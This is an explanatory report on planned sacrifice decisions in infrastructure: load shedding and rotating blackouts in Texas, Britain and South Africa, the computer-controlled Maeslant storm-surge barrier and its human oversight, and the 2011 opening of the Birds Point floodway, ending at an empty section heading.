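FERC and NERC found that most of the gas production and processing facilities they surveyed had no protection from manual load shedding. In Texas, a facility got onto the critical list only if its owner applied to the local utility, and ERCOT did not know about facilities whose owners had not applied. The form for gas facilities that served power stations excluded "field services", a category that usually covers producers. At least one producer had enrolled some of its sites in the emergency programme that allowed ERCOT to switch them off. An inquiry into a similar freeze in 2011 had already recommended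 that utilities review whether gas facilities should count as critical.

The inquiry could not measure how much the load shedding reduced the gas supply. The storm was also bringing down power lines, and many gas facilities had never been identified as critical. The companies reported production for 24-hour periods starting at 9 a.m., so staff could not separate the hours before the first load-shedding order from those after it.

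Load shedding made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Loss of power from every cause, including fallen lines, accounted for a little over a fifth of the decline in gas production (the inquiry's report gives both 21.5 and 23.5 per cent for the whole event), and load shedding caused at most part of that. Freezing and other effects of the weather, including precautionary shutdowns, caused 58 per cent of the decline. Of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems, 60 per cent had already had outages or reduced output by 14 February, before ERCOT shed any load. At processing plants, the share of losses due to power cuts rose from 15 per cent on 14 February to 21 per cent on 17 February. The feedback would produce such a rise, but more storm damage could have done so too.

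Texas revised the application form in March 2021. A state law passed that June required regulators to write rules for designating gas facilities as critical, and limited the status to facilities prepared to operate in severe weather. That condition makes sense, because protecting the power supply to a well that will freeze anyway takes a feeder out of the rotation pool without yielding any gas.

Protecting even a working gas plant can lengthen other customers' outages. It reduces the load that has to be shed, but it also removes demand from the pool of circuits that share the blackouts. Other customers spend less time without power only if the generation saved, divided by the demand removed from the pool, is greater than the fraction of time they are already off. In the 71 per cent example, each megawatt of newly protected demand has to keep more than 0.71 MW of generation running. A large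 processing plant could easily do that, but a small well on a long rural feeder might not, because protecting the feeder also protects hundreds of homes.

### Britain's published rota

The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) sets out a timetable of rotating blackouts for a long electricity shortage. It divides the unprotected customers in each distribution area into 18 lettered load blocks of nearly equal demand, and each day into eight three-hour periods. A published table shows which blocks lose power in each period of the week at each of 18 levels of shortage.

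At level 1, one block is off at a time, so each goes without power for about nine hours a week. At level 9, half the blocks are off at a time. Nine blocks may then have to go off as nine others come back, which can take up to an hour because the companies stagger the switching to avoid sudden swings in demand. At level 18, all the blocks are off and there is no rotation.

The government expects to use a simpler plan in most cases, when the shortage lasts only for the morning or evening peak. The companies cut power to the blocks in alphabetical order, and if block K was the last to lose power in one emergency, block L goes first in the next. Unlike the rotation formula, this plan takes into account which blocks lost power in earlier emergencies.

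The choice of level follows a daily timetable. By 2 p.m., NESO, the national system operator, tells the energy department's emergency team which level it thinks will be necessary the next day. The team confirms a plan by 3 p.m., and NESO sends the distribution companies their switching schedules by 5:30 p.m. The next day's rota starts at 12:30 a.m.

A site that wants protection must provide a service on an approved list, which has four tiers:

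- energy infrastructure that the system needs, including gas compressor stations
- major hospitals
- other essential services, such as emergency control rooms and water treatment works
- industrial plants that repeated power cuts would seriously damage or stop for more than 12 hours

NESO is also responsible for advising on other energy sites that the whole system depends on, so the top tier does not rely entirely on owners nominating their own sites.

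Most applicants must also show that they cannot manage with a standby generator. The site should have its own feeder or share one with very little other demand. If it does not, the distribution company can tell it to pay for a separate feeder, so that neighbours are not exempted too and more demand remains available to disconnect. The companies check each listing every two years and remove sites that do not reply. In a severe enough shortage, even protected sites may lose power, and the companies then decide at their discretion who stays connected, giving priority to preserving life.

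Newcastle airport applied for protection under this code after the 2019 blackout. The rota would not have helped it that day, because the code does not cover sudden losses of generation. NESO explained in an earlier proposal that operators also could not use the rota's blocks when they had to cut between 20 and 40 per cent of demand quickly, so they could not spare critical sites even where the equipment allowed it.

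The industry has since drawn up a short-notice rota, the Demand Control Rotation Protocol, for shortages that NESO can foresee at least eight hours ahead. It uses the same blocks and protected list and does not need emergency powers from the government. NESO's *GC0176* (2025) proposed writing it into the grid code, with a review every five years. For faster cuts, distribution companies would have four blocks of about 5 per cent each.

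The UK Government published the current emergency code on 13 April 2026, after what it described as a routine review that began in 2023. The government can activate the code if a prolonged shortage occurs.

### South Africa's numbered levels

South Africa wrote its code after load shedding across the country in 2008, and has used it often. The first edition, in 2010, stopped at level 4, which cut 25 per cent of demand, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa now has 16 stages of load shedding*. (South Africans call the levels stages.) After the country needed level 6 in 2019, the second edition extended the scale to eight levels. At the highest, a customer could be without power for 16 hours in every 32.

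South Africa's energy regulator, NERSA, approved a third edition of the load-shedding code in 2024, with 16 stages. Reports differ on how long power would be off at the highest stage. Engineering News' *Updated loadshedding code includes up to 16 stages to reduce grid-collapse risk*, written before the approval, put it at 24 hours in every 32, which means customers would still take turns. BusinessTech's *New load shedding stages for South Africa*, written afterwards, said that power would effectively be off for the full 32 hours, except for the 20 per cent of demand excluded as critical. In that case there would be no rotation, because all other customers would be off at the same time.

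Before the third edition, operators had no plan beyond level 8 and would have had to improvise. The extra levels give them instructions for those conditions, but equipment still limits how selectively they can cut power. NERSA's *NRS 048-9 Edition 3* (2024) acknowledges that some customers who would suffer badly in an outage share networks with others, and that few customers have smart meters.

### What people gain from knowing the timetable

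A household that knows when its power will be cut can charge a phone, cook early or arrange to be somewhere with power. Customers can also check whether they are getting more than their share of cuts. In Britain, they could find their rota by entering a postcode on a public website, according to National Grid's *Rota load disconnections*, but the times would appear only after the authorities had approved the cuts.

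Publication can also explain differences that look unfair. National Grid's *Rota Load Disconnection*, a public dataset, matches postcodes to load blocks and marks customers the rota will not cut with the letter V. Some of these customers are protected sites, and others share a circuit with one. FERC and NERC suggested that American utilities consider sharing similar information, because people who had been without power for hours could see lights on nearby and did not know why.

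A published timetable is only a forecast of who will lose power. Eskom, South Africa's state power company, has warned that the load-shedding level can change at short notice if something else goes wrong on the system, so a family that planned around level 2 may face level 4. In Britain, distribution companies may leave an area connected when its small generators are supplying more than its customers use. Some people would then keep their power even though the rota had scheduled a cut.

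The plan itself can also alarm the public. When NERSA approved the 16 levels, many South Africans took this to mean much deeper cuts were coming. The regulator had to explain that it was trying to prevent a total blackout, from which the country might take weeks to recover, according to Creamer Media's *Stage 16 loadshedding code seeks to reduce human error* (2024).

NESO plans to publish only a summary of the short-notice protocol, because it considers the detailed instructions to network companies a security risk. Customers could still learn their block and likely hours without those details, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the companies had followed the instructions.

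## Storm-surge barriers that close on a computer's decision

A computer decides whether to close the gates of the Maeslant Barrier near Rotterdam, and people watch in case it is wrong. This gives the computer more authority than in a rotating blackout, where people decide when the cuts start and how deep they go. The system is called BOS, from the Dutch for "decision and support system". It has been fully operational since October 1998, according to *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999). Two of that paper's three authors worked for CMG, the contractor that built BOS and is now part of the IT company CGI.

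### From a forecast to a closed river

BOS collects weather forecasts and measurements of wind and water level. It uses a hydraulic model to predict the flow of the Rhine and Meuse and the water levels at Rotterdam and Dordrecht. The system repeats the prediction every ten minutes, according to CGI.

BOS switches from rest to operation when the forecast water level at Rotterdam reaches 2.30 metres above Dutch datum (roughly the average level of the North Sea). At 2.60 metres, it calls a team to the barrier. It closes the gates if the forecast exceeds 3.00 metres at Rotterdam or 2.90 metres at Dordrecht.

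The gates normally rest in docks on the two banks. BOS first sends a message to the port's control centre, then has the docks filled with water so that the hollow gates float. The dock doors open, machines push the gates into the river, and the gates fill with water and sink to the bottom. BOS controls this equipment through two other systems. It sends commands to BesW, which controls the pumps, valves and doors, and BesW sends commands to BesL, which controls the machines that move the gates. When each operation is complete, the control system reports back and BOS issues the next command.

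The port gets a warning but cannot veto the closure. If the port does not confirm BOS's message within a time limit, BOS issues a warning and continues. In *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues recount that engineers who modelled the sequence first assumed BOS had to wait for this confirmation before filling the docks, and that experts on the barrier corrected them.

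### Who loses when the gates close, and when they stay open

The most obvious loss is to shipping at one of Europe's largest ports, which CGI puts in the millions of euros. A port spokesperson expected the first storm closure, in 2007, to affect about 60 ships, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Netherlands on full alert as big storm approaches* (2007). Water also piles up against the seaward side of the gates, which raised the level at Hoek van Holland, near the river mouth, a few decimetres above the forecast during the 2007 closure.

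A closed barrier holds back the river as well as the sea. The Rhine and Meuse keep flowing towards it, so closing too early or for too long can flood the land behind it with river water. If the river rises well above the sea, it can also destroy the gates by pushing on them from the wrong side. The designers therefore set a stricter limit on the software failing to open the barrier than on it failing to close it.

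Leaving the gates open below 3 metres is also a sacrifice decision, because some quays and neighbourhoods in the area lie outside the dikes and start to flood well before the water reaches that level. Maassluis, a town a few kilometres upstream of the barrier, has a flood plan for such land, and its first phase starts at 2.00 metres, according to the municipality (Gemeente Maassluis). The barrier could keep the water out of these places between 2 and 3 metres, but under the rule it stays open so that ships can pass.

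### The claim that people fail once in a thousand times

Chaudron and colleagues explained the choice of a computer with a single figure, a one-in-a-thousand probability that people fail at complex tasks such as deciding when to close the barrier and then closing it. They cited no study for this. CGI also gives no source for saying it is "scientifically proven" that a person fails once in every thousand decisions, so the claim is best treated as the contractor's own.

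The figure mattered because of the target for the barrier as a whole, which was to fail to close no more than once in a thousand times. A person who failed that often would use up the entire allowance before a single pump or valve had gone wrong. The designers limited the software to one failure to close in 10,000, a tenth of the allowance. (CGI and Goorden and colleagues give an even stricter limit of one in 100,000.)

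The conclusion follows if the figure is right, but there is little reason to trust the figure, because a tired operator alone at a console and a team with a day's warning are unlikely to make mistakes at the same rate. The target has also changed, and the legal limit is now one failure in a hundred, according to *Definitief BIT-advies project BEST2DO* (2023), a report by the Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, the board that reviews Dutch government IT projects. A person who failed once in a thousand times would account for only a tenth of the failures allowed.

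### What the software checks covered

BOS had to be more reliable than testing could show. CGI estimated that a sufficient test would take at least 2,000 years. The developers therefore also used formal methods, which involve describing a system in mathematical notation so that people or software can check the description for errors.

They used a notation called Promela to describe how the parts of BOS communicate with each other and with outside systems. A program called Spin then explored the states that this model could reach, checking for problems such as two processes waiting for each other forever. It found significant errors and omissions in early designs. They used a second notation, Z, to specify what each function had to do. The tool they used for Z caught simple inconsistencies but could not detect missing cases, so people had to check for those by hand.

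Programmers then wrote about 450,000 lines of code by hand from 20,000 lines of formal specification. Chaudron and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved any of the code correct.

In 2010, researchers found discrepancies between the specification and the code for a component called "Determine Excessive Water Level". Goorden and colleagues found that the original developers had never formalized the script containing the rules for when and how to close the barrier. The script existed only as text, and often listed steps without explaining why they had to happen in that order. Goorden and colleagues also warned that few people in industry still understand Z and Promela, so another company might struggle to reuse the old specifications.

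The most thorough check so far covers BesW, the system that carries out BOS's orders. In *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system*, Beers, Booy and colleagues (2025) translated its design into a model with about 500 trillion possible states and tested 40 properties, such as the rule that the "open door" step ends only when at least two switches show that the door is open. Of these, 36 held immediately and three held after rewording. Experts had deliberately made one of those three false to test the method, which caught the error. The last property failed because it came from an outdated specification.

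Building the model also exposed a fault in the official design document. If some pumps malfunctioned, the system could switch on more pumps than the power supply allowed. The check covered only a limited set of water levels and left out some combinations of failed pumps and valves. The Dutch government keeps the full model secret for national security, so outsiders can read the properties but cannot repeat the test.

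Even a perfect proof that the software follows its rules would not show that the forecast is right. Between 1990 and 2004, errors in the national storm-surge service's forecasts for Hoek van Holland had a standard deviation of 12.3 cm, and the water came on average 6.7 cm higher than forecast, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Verslag van de stormvloed van 9 november 2007* (2007). If the errors followed a bell curve, the water would rise above 3.00 metres about two times in five after a forecast of 2.90 metres. BOS makes its own forecasts for Rotterdam, which may be more accurate, but forecasts will still sometimes fall below any fixed threshold when the water rises above it, or the reverse.

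### A barrier less reliable than its design

In 2006 Rijkswaterstaat reported that the Maeslant barrier did not meet its reliability requirements, which allowed it to fail to close at most once in 1,000 times and fail to open at most once in 10,000. In *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, Bijl (2006) explained that the latest analysis put the chance of failing to close at up to one in 100 for the coming winter. An outside review judged that rate realistic, provided Rijkswaterstaat completed a programme to improve management and maintenance.

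When the barrier is more likely to fail, the dikes behind it have to withstand higher water to provide the same level of safety. Bijl calculated that the change in failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in 100 raised the water level used to test the dikes between the barrier and Rotterdam by up to about 20 cm. At one in 50, the increase would be almost 40 cm. Rijkswaterstaat also studied whether it could offset the effect by closing the barrier at 2.80 metres, according to its *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding*. That would have moved some of the cost from dike owners to the port.

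If storms require a closure once every ten years, a barrier that fails to close once in 1,000 attempts will miss one closure every 10,000 years on average. If it fails once in 100 attempts, it will miss one every 1,000 years. A missed closure might not flood the city, since the dikes may still hold.

Faulty software does not seem to be the main problem, at least in the systems that move the gates. The Adviescollege examined about 2,100 incidents over 12 years at the Maeslant Barrier and the smaller Hartel Barrier nearby, which BOS also controls, and traced none to errors in the existing software. However, the reviewers could obtain only a small part of the log files, and their inquiry covered the gate-control systems, not BOS. They advised Rijkswaterstaat to replace the ageing hardware but keep the software unless it turned out to be unreliable, because new software would have to be proven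 reliable from scratch.

The people on duty also count towards the barrier's official reliability. According to a contract notice on TED (2023), the European Union's procurement site, the operational team makes an important contribution to meeting the legal limit because its members can intervene manually. When an upgrade to BesW ran late and made a failure more likely, Rijkswaterstaat compensated by adding people to the team. The original argument for BOS, two decades earlier, was that people were too unreliable to make the decision.

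The risk that the barrier will not reopen has received less attention. Bijl noted that the method for calculating water levels behind the barrier left out this risk. Twenty years later, the government's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) still discussed it among the failures that the models do not include.

### The closures of 2007, 2018 and 2023

On 8 November 2007, forecasters expected the water at Hoek van Holland to reach 2.90 metres. The manager of the Maeslant barrier had temporarily lowered the trigger level, and the gates began to move at 23:06. A second high tide followed the next afternoon, and the river did not fully reopen until 21:35 that day. Nearly 20 specialists were at the barrier throughout, according to *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007) in the water-industry magazine H2O. A spokesperson told the magazine that low-lying quays in Rotterdam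 would have flooded if the gates had stayed open.

Rijkswaterstaat lowered the closure threshold again in January 2018, to 2.60 metres, to test the barrier under storm conditions, Dutch Water Sector reported. In both years BOS carried out a closure that its normal rule would not have ordered. Changing the threshold beforehand had the same effect as overriding the computer in the control room, so the people who control an automated barrier include whoever can change its threshold.

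BOS first closed the barrier at its normal trigger on 21 December 2023, during Storm Pia. Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues (2024) published an official account in *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, with a section by Don de Bake, who led the operation:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 01:00 | BOS pages the operational team |
| 03:00 | The team is in place on both banks and at the Hartel Barrier; the expected closing time is 20:10 |
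| 12:10 | The port receives an advance warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping and has two hours to do so |
| 18:30 | The signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates leave their docks |
| 21:30 | Both gates are on the riverbed |
| 02:00 | The river is now higher than the sea |
| 04:00 | The gates are afloat, and return to their docks within half an hour |
| 05:00 | Shipping resumes |
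| 06:00 | The team disbands |

BOS directed the entire closure while the team supervised. De Bake recorded that the team did not have to step in. The port's staff stopped the ships.

The team assembled 17 hours before the closure, so lack of time to think was not the reason for leaving the decision to BOS. The expected closing time also stayed the same all day, which made the computer's decision easy to supervise. A forecast that kept moving above and below the threshold would have been a harder test of whether the team knew when to overrule the computer.

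It is hard to tell whether the closure was necessary. The national forecasters had predicted 3.00 metres at Rotterdam with the barrier open, which was the threshold for closing it. With the barrier closed, the water there reached 2.44 metres, and nobody could measure what it would have reached otherwise. The peak at Hoek van Holland was 3.13 metres, 3 cm above the forecast, which suggests the prediction was good. But the closed gates may have raised the water there, as they had in 2007. Forecasts for the same storm were much less accurate elsewhere. At Delfzijl, in the north-east, the water peaked 58 cm below the prediction.

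### A second storm before the repairs are finished

A closure might damage the barrier, and another storm could arrive before engineers repair it. Records of real storms are too short to show how often this would happen. *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (Van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017) instead uses 35 years of archived seasonal weather forecasts. Each forecast describes weather that could plausibly have occurred, and together they provide more than 6,000 years of simulated storms.

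One study started from an estimate of one closure every ten years and found that two closures would fall within the same month about once in 150 years. If closures were independent and spread evenly over the year, the chance of another in the month after a closure would be about one in 120, so a pair would occur about once in 1,200 years. Pairs are more common than that because surges come mostly in winter and often in clusters. The estimate of 150 years could be wrong by more than a factor of two.

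Single closures double in frequency with each 18 cm of sea-level rise, while pairs of closures within a month double with each 10 cm. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimated that a rise of 15 to 40 cm by 2050 would make such a pair three to 14 times as likely.

Higher seas also leave less time for maintenance. Crews work from mid-April to the end of September and have to stop when the water at the barrier reaches 1.70 metres, because waves can cut off access and water can spill into the docks. Rijkswaterstaat is considering winter work too, but would have to be sure the barrier could still close in a storm.

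Since late 2021, staff have used a model that turns 50 different weather forecasts into a probability of high water over the coming days. The model reports that work is safe only if the chance of exceeding the limit is 1 per cent or less. Trace-Kleeberg, Saman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the role of a probabilistic model for guiding storm surge barrier maintenance*, ran it on 5,802 past forecasts, using the 1.70 metre limit and looking up to three days ahead:

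| Accepted chance of high water | False alarms | Missed high water |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,626 | 1 |
| 10% | 667 | 36 |
| 50% | 121 | 287 |

At the 1 per cent setting, the model would have stopped work on a third of the occasions when the water stayed low. It would have missed once, by 10 cm, in January 2016. Raising the setting to 10 per cent avoids 959 false alarms but adds 35 misses, or one for every 27 false alarms avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much danger to the crew is acceptable for the sake of better maintenance, which cannot be determined from the data. The staff chose 1 per cent on expert judgement.

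### Barriers that people close

Rijkswaterstaat also runs the Eastern Scheldt barrier in the south-west of the country, where people give the order to close. The trigger is again a forecast water level of 3.00 metres, here just outside the barrier. On 21 December 2023, an automatic message at 10:11 warned of a peak of 3.20 metres that evening. The team gathered at the barrier, prepared it and closed it.

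Deciding when to reopen the barrier that night was harder. Staff can raise the gates only when the sea is lower than the water inside, and the low tide after the storm was unusually high. For some time they did not know whether they would have to keep the barrier closed through the next high tide, but the sea eventually fell just far enough for them to open it.

The same agency, using a trigger of the same height, gave the decision to a computer at one barrier and to people at the Eastern Scheldt barrier. That makes it difficult to argue that people cannot do the job. But the Eastern Scheldt also has an emergency closing system, so it combines people and automation in a different way. It also closes more often. By January 2018 staff had closed it 27 times, according to Dutch Water Sector, or a little less than once a year.

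Operators of London's Thames Barrier get far more practice. Dutch Water Sector counted 180 closures between 1984 and January 2018, more than five a year. Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues note that the barrier also closed in May 2020, though it had never before needed to close later in the year than March.

Frequent closures give staff experience and reveal faults in equipment, but the Maeslant Barrier has only one full test closure a year and may go a decade without a storm that requires closing it. People lose skills they rarely use, which is a better argument for automation than the one-in-a-thousand figure. But the software is also rarely tested in real storms, and staff must still know enough to take over from it. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, reports that Rijkswaterstaat has been studying a simulator to help staff maintain their knowledge.

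## Floodways: flooding chosen land to save other places

People who operate floodways get even less practice than the team at the Maeslant Barrier. The Army has opened the floodway at Birds Point, Missouri, only in 1937 and 2011, and nobody who worked on the second opening had taken part in the first.

The floodway lies across the Mississippi from Cairo. Congress approved it in the Flood Control Act of 1928, after a disastrous flood in 1927 showed that levees alone could not contain the river. Its 130,000 acres lie between two levees. The frontline levee follows the river for 56 miles, while the setback levee takes a straighter 36-mile route three to ten miles further west. There is a 1,500-foot gap between the levees at the southern end, and in many floods the river backs up through it and covers the lowest fields, even when nobody has opened the floodway.

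### Levees of different heights

Engineers describe each levee's height by the reading on the Cairo gauge at which the river would reach the top of the levee. The setback levee is at 65.5 feet, and most of the frontline levee is at 62.5 feet. The frontline levee also has two fuse plugs, 11 miles long at the upper end and five miles long at the lower end, which are mostly at 60.5 feet on the gauge. Engineers have buried plastic pipes in parts of the upper fuse plug, and in an emergency, crews pump liquid explosive into them. These parts are two feet higher than the rest of the fuse plug, which gives the crews somewhere dry to work.

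In the largest flood the designers planned for, 2.36 million cubic feet of water a second would pass Cairo. The floodway would take 550,000 of that and lower the river there by about seven feet.

Jadwin's 55-foot trigger did not last. After the 1937 opening, the Army's chief of engineers told Congress that he no longer considered any plan satisfactory if it relied on deliberately flooding people's homes, even when the government had paid for the right. Congress kept the floodway but agreed to higher levees in 1965. Camillo reports that the higher levees, together with new reservoirs, would reduce the floodway's expected use from once in 17 years to once in 80. By the 1950s, farmers had cleared nearly all the woodland in the floodway, and almost 10,000 people lived there. Less frequent flooding gave people more reason to invest in the land, which would make each flood more costly.

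People can still influence when a fuse plug lets water through by changing its height. In March 1973, as a precaution, the Army sent 15 bulldozers to raise the upper fuse plug by two feet along its whole length, and they finished in less than 48 hours. Landowners were delighted that someone was at last defending their side of the levee.

In the early 1980s the Mississippi River Commission planned to open the floodway with explosives at four places. Landowners sued and won an injunction in 1983, but an appeals court overturned it the next year. The judges held that the law left the decision to open the floodway to the agency, and that courts could not review it.

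### The steps of the 1986 plan

The commission then wrote the plan that was still in force in 2011. Only the commission's president may order the opening. He consults the chief of engineers, and the other six members advise him.

| Step | Cairo gauge in the plan | Cairo gauge in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Barges leave Memphis with the explosives | 56 feet | 56.5 feet, 26 April |
| President may open the floodway early if the levees show severe strain | 58 feet | Above 58 feet by 28 April; he did not |
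| Crews start preparing the upper fuse plug | 59 feet | 57.9 feet, 27 April |
| Crews finish preparing it | 60 feet | Above 61 feet, evening of 2 May |
| Floodway opens if the river is still expected to rise | Before 61 feet | 61.7 feet, 2 May |

The Army took the first steps on time or early and the last ones late. The delay began when crews were due to fill the pipes.

Crews loaded the barges on 25 April, when the river stood at 54.5 feet. The forecast crest rose to 61 feet the next day, and Walsh, as the commission's president, sent the barges to Hickman, Kentucky, about six hours from the levee. On 27 April the forecast fell to 60.5 feet, partly because engineers were holding back water in upstream reservoirs. The rain stopped that night.

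On the levee that afternoon, James Lloyd, one of the plan's developers, warned Walsh not to fill the pipes unless he intended to blow them up. The plan assumed that crews could safely remove the explosive if the river fell. Lloyd knew from experience that removal took weeks or months, and residents could not go home until it was finished. There was also no spare explosive in Memphis for a second attempt. Under the plan, filling the pipes was only a preparatory step, but after Lloyd's advice Walsh treated it as almost the same as deciding to detonate.

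On the morning of 28 April the river was at 58.7 feet. The general in charge of the Ohio basin recommended filling the pipes as soon as possible. Colonel Vernie Reichling, the Memphis district commander, thought the levees were not yet in bad enough condition to justify opening the floodway and advised keeping the barges at Hickman. Walsh agreed with Reichling. That evening, engineers at Cairo found a sand boil, a place where water flows under a levee and comes up on the dry side, carrying soil with it. If enough soil washes out, the levee can collapse. The boil grew from nine inches to two feet across in a short time, and a crew worked all night to build a ten-foot-high ring of cinders around it.

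By 30 April the engineers had found two more large boils. Reichling asked to move the barges to the levee, but Walsh sent them only part of the way. Cairo's mayor ordered everyone to leave by midnight, when the river was at 59.15 feet, according to the Southeast Missourian. More rain began that night.

At 10 a.m. on 1 May, Reichling asked permission to fill the pipes. Walsh refused but sent the barges to the levee. At 3 p.m., with the forecast crest now at 61.8 feet, he agreed. Lightning then kept the crews from starting until 5 a.m. the next day, 19 hours after Reichling's request.

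By the morning of 2 May the forecast had risen to 63.5 feet. Crews were using the liquid explosive faster than expected, so they shortened the planned opening from 11,000 to 9,000 feet to save enough for an outlet at the lower end. Walsh told Missouri's governor at about 4:30 p.m. that he would open the floodway that night.

### Missouri's attempt to stop the plan

Missouri had sued on 25 April, arguing that the flood would wash farm chemicals into the state's waters and that the Corps was abusing its discretion. Illinois and Kentucky joined the case to defend the plan. A federal judge heard five hours of testimony on 28 April and ruled against Missouri the next day. An appeals court refused to intervene on 30 April, as did the Supreme Court on 1 May.

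Missouri's best argument was that explosives might be unnecessary. The state's *Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2011) pointed out that the fuse plugs were lower than the other levees, so the river would flow over them first and relieve the pressure on the rest. An explosion would instead send a fifteen-foot wall of water across the fields, scouring the soil and destroying buildings. The farmers' insurance also did not cover man-made floods but might cover natural overtopping. The plan stated that the Corps expected overtopping before it decided whether to use explosives, and Missouri argued that this meant overtopping had to come first.

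The Illinois Attorney General replied in the *Memorandum of the State of Illinois in Opposition* (2011) that the sentence described an expectation and did not oblige the Corps to wait. The state added that 60 per cent of the floodway was already under water and that the government had bought the right to flood most of the land.

The sand boils were the best evidence against Missouri's argument, which assumed that the other levees would hold as long as the water stayed below their tops. Cairo's defences were weakening from underneath while the river was still more than a foot too low to flow over the fuse plug. By the morning of 2 May, about 14 hours before the explosion, water was flowing over the fuse plug as Missouri had wanted, but the river at Cairo kept rising.

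### What the opening achieved

The explosives went off at 10:03 p.m. Koenig and Holmes (2013), in *Documenting the Stages and Streamflows Associated With the 2011 Activation*, found that the river at Cairo fell nearly half a foot in the first hour and nearly a foot in the first six. Three days later, the river there was at 59.6 feet, almost four feet below the crest forecast for that day.

The immediate fall is the more certain figure, but it understates the floodway's effect because the river was still rising. The same dispute arose in 1937, when critics saw the gauge drop by 0.4 feet and ridiculed an estimate that the floodway had lowered the river by 3.5 feet. The four-foot figure depends on the forecast, which could have been wrong. At its peak the floodway took about 400,000 cubic feet a second, which was below its design capacity but roughly a fifth of the peak flow at Cairo.

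The flood displaced 230 people. Camillo cites estimates of $85 million in lost crops and $156 million in wider economic losses, not counting damage to buildings and roads. The soil recovered better than Missouri had feared. An agronomist at the University of Missouri later estimated that the flood had permanently damaged less than 1 per cent of the farmland, though one farmer had testified that his land could be unproductive for years.

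According to KRCU's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013), the Corps calculated that its levees and floodwalls prevented $234 billion of damage in the 2011 flood, which caused $2.8 billion. That estimate covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much damage the floodway prevented. Calculating that would require estimating which levees would have failed without it.

### Whether the general waited too long

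*How the Army Corps' Hesitation Nearly Destroyed a City*, by ProPublica and Reveal, blames Walsh for millions of dollars of avoidable damage. Cairo was a poor, mostly Black city of 2,800 people, and a local pastor said he was certain the Corps would not have stalled for a wealthier, whiter one. Camillo, who wrote the Corps' official history and later became the commission's executive director, told the reporters that Walsh had considered only the river and the levees.

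The best evidence of avoidable damage comes from a 2012 report by the Illinois Department of Natural Resources, which the article quotes. If the Corps had opened the floodway when the river was one foot lower, 41 of the nearly 200 flooded buildings in the county around Cairo would have stayed dry. Opening it when the river was two feet lower would have prevented more than $1 million in damage to buildings in the county. Cairo's floodwall held, so most of this damage was outside the city.

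To open the floodway with the river one foot lower, the Corps would have had to act at about 4 a.m. on 2 May, 18 hours earlier than it did. That is close to what the plan called for, since the river was about to pass 61 feet. To open it with the river two feet lower, the Corps would have had to act on 1 May, when the river was still below 60 feet. The plan allowed an opening at that level only if the levees were under severe strain. If the boils at Cairo counted as severe strain, it is fair to accuse Walsh of waiting for days. Otherwise, he opened the floodway less than a day late.

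Walsh prepared the floodway later than the plan required. The river passed 60 feet in the late afternoon of 1 May, and his staff estimated that the preparations would take 18 hours, so crews would have had to start around midnight the night before to be ready in time. That time had already passed when Walsh refused Reichling's request on the morning of 1 May.

Waiting had some value. If the second storm had missed the Ohio valley, the river might have crested at 60.5 feet and the farms might have survived. If waiting caused $5 million of extra damage around Cairo, against crop losses of $85 million from opening the floodway, then even a 6 per cent chance of not having to open it would have made waiting worthwhile on those losses alone. But this leaves out the danger to life. A 2015 study quoted in the article found that Cairo's defences had been very close to failure, which would have put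 22 feet of water in the city. The study counted all 2,900 residents as still there. The mayor estimated on the evening of 1 May that 70 per cent had left, which would still have left more than 800 people at risk.

The evidence about Walsh's motives is weaker. ProPublica reported that he held back one step because it would "create a stir with the public, the press and politicians". Camillo's history does give this reason, but the same passage gives two others, that Walsh still thought the opening might be unnecessary and that he remembered Lloyd's advice. Even so, a decision-maker who worries about a public or political reaction will tend to favour people who can provoke it. The landowners had a neighbour on the commission and a congresswoman who arranged a meeting with the general.

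Not everyone in the floodway had that kind of access. Pinhook, which Camillo's history does not mention, was a town founded by Black sharecroppers who could not buy land elsewhere. It had fewer than 50 residents when the flood destroyed it.

A computer set to act at 61 feet would have given the order on the morning of 2 May, soon after crews had started filling the pipes and before enough explosive was in place. Automating this last step would have helped only if people had completed the earlier ones. An explosive that crews could remove in a day would have been more useful, because Walsh could then have prepared the floodway on time and still waited for a better forecast.

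### Overtopping, explosives and gates

Engineers have looked for a way to operate the floodway without explosives. In 1990 the Memphis district studied a plan to raise the upper fuse plug to 64.5 feet and let the river flow over it. This would have flooded the farms less often, but hydraulic models showed it could raise the river by 3.7 feet at Cairo and 2.2 feet at Hickman. Strengthening other levees and floodwalls to hold the higher water would have cost $140 million. The commission endorsed the plan in 1992, but Congress never acted on it. The district also considered buying all the land in the floodway for more than $200 million and leasing it back to farmers at their own risk, but concluded that the cost was not justified.

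Overtopping needs no order or crew, but it is hard to predict how quickly the levee will erode. Explosives make a large opening at once, but nobody can close it until the flood is over. In 2011 the river kept flowing into the floodway until 8 June. Explosives are not fully reliable either. Three days after the main explosion, a substitute explosive that the Corps used at a third site only partly broke the levee.

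Gates offer much more control. The Morganza floodway, further down the Mississippi in Louisiana, has 125 of them. The Corps plans to open it when the river is carrying 1.5 million cubic feet a second at Red River Landing and is still rising. The trigger is flow rather than water height because the height of a given flow varies as the riverbed changes. In May 2011 engineers opened some of the gates gradually, which gave people and animals more time to get away. That spring the Corps used three of the river's floodways at once for the first time, according to the ENR article *Michael Walsh*.

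That control also makes gates easier to use. The government has to rebuild a levee after blowing it up, so officials have a strong reason to wait. Opening a gate costs very little, and people who live behind one may reasonably fear that officials will flood them more often. But in the 1920s, when the commission proposed a floodway through Arkansas and Louisiana with a gated structure or concrete weir, Camillo reports that local people found this easier to accept than a fuse plug. They also had other reasons to prefer the commission's version, which was smaller and avoided the more valuable land.

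### Levee breaks that nobody approved

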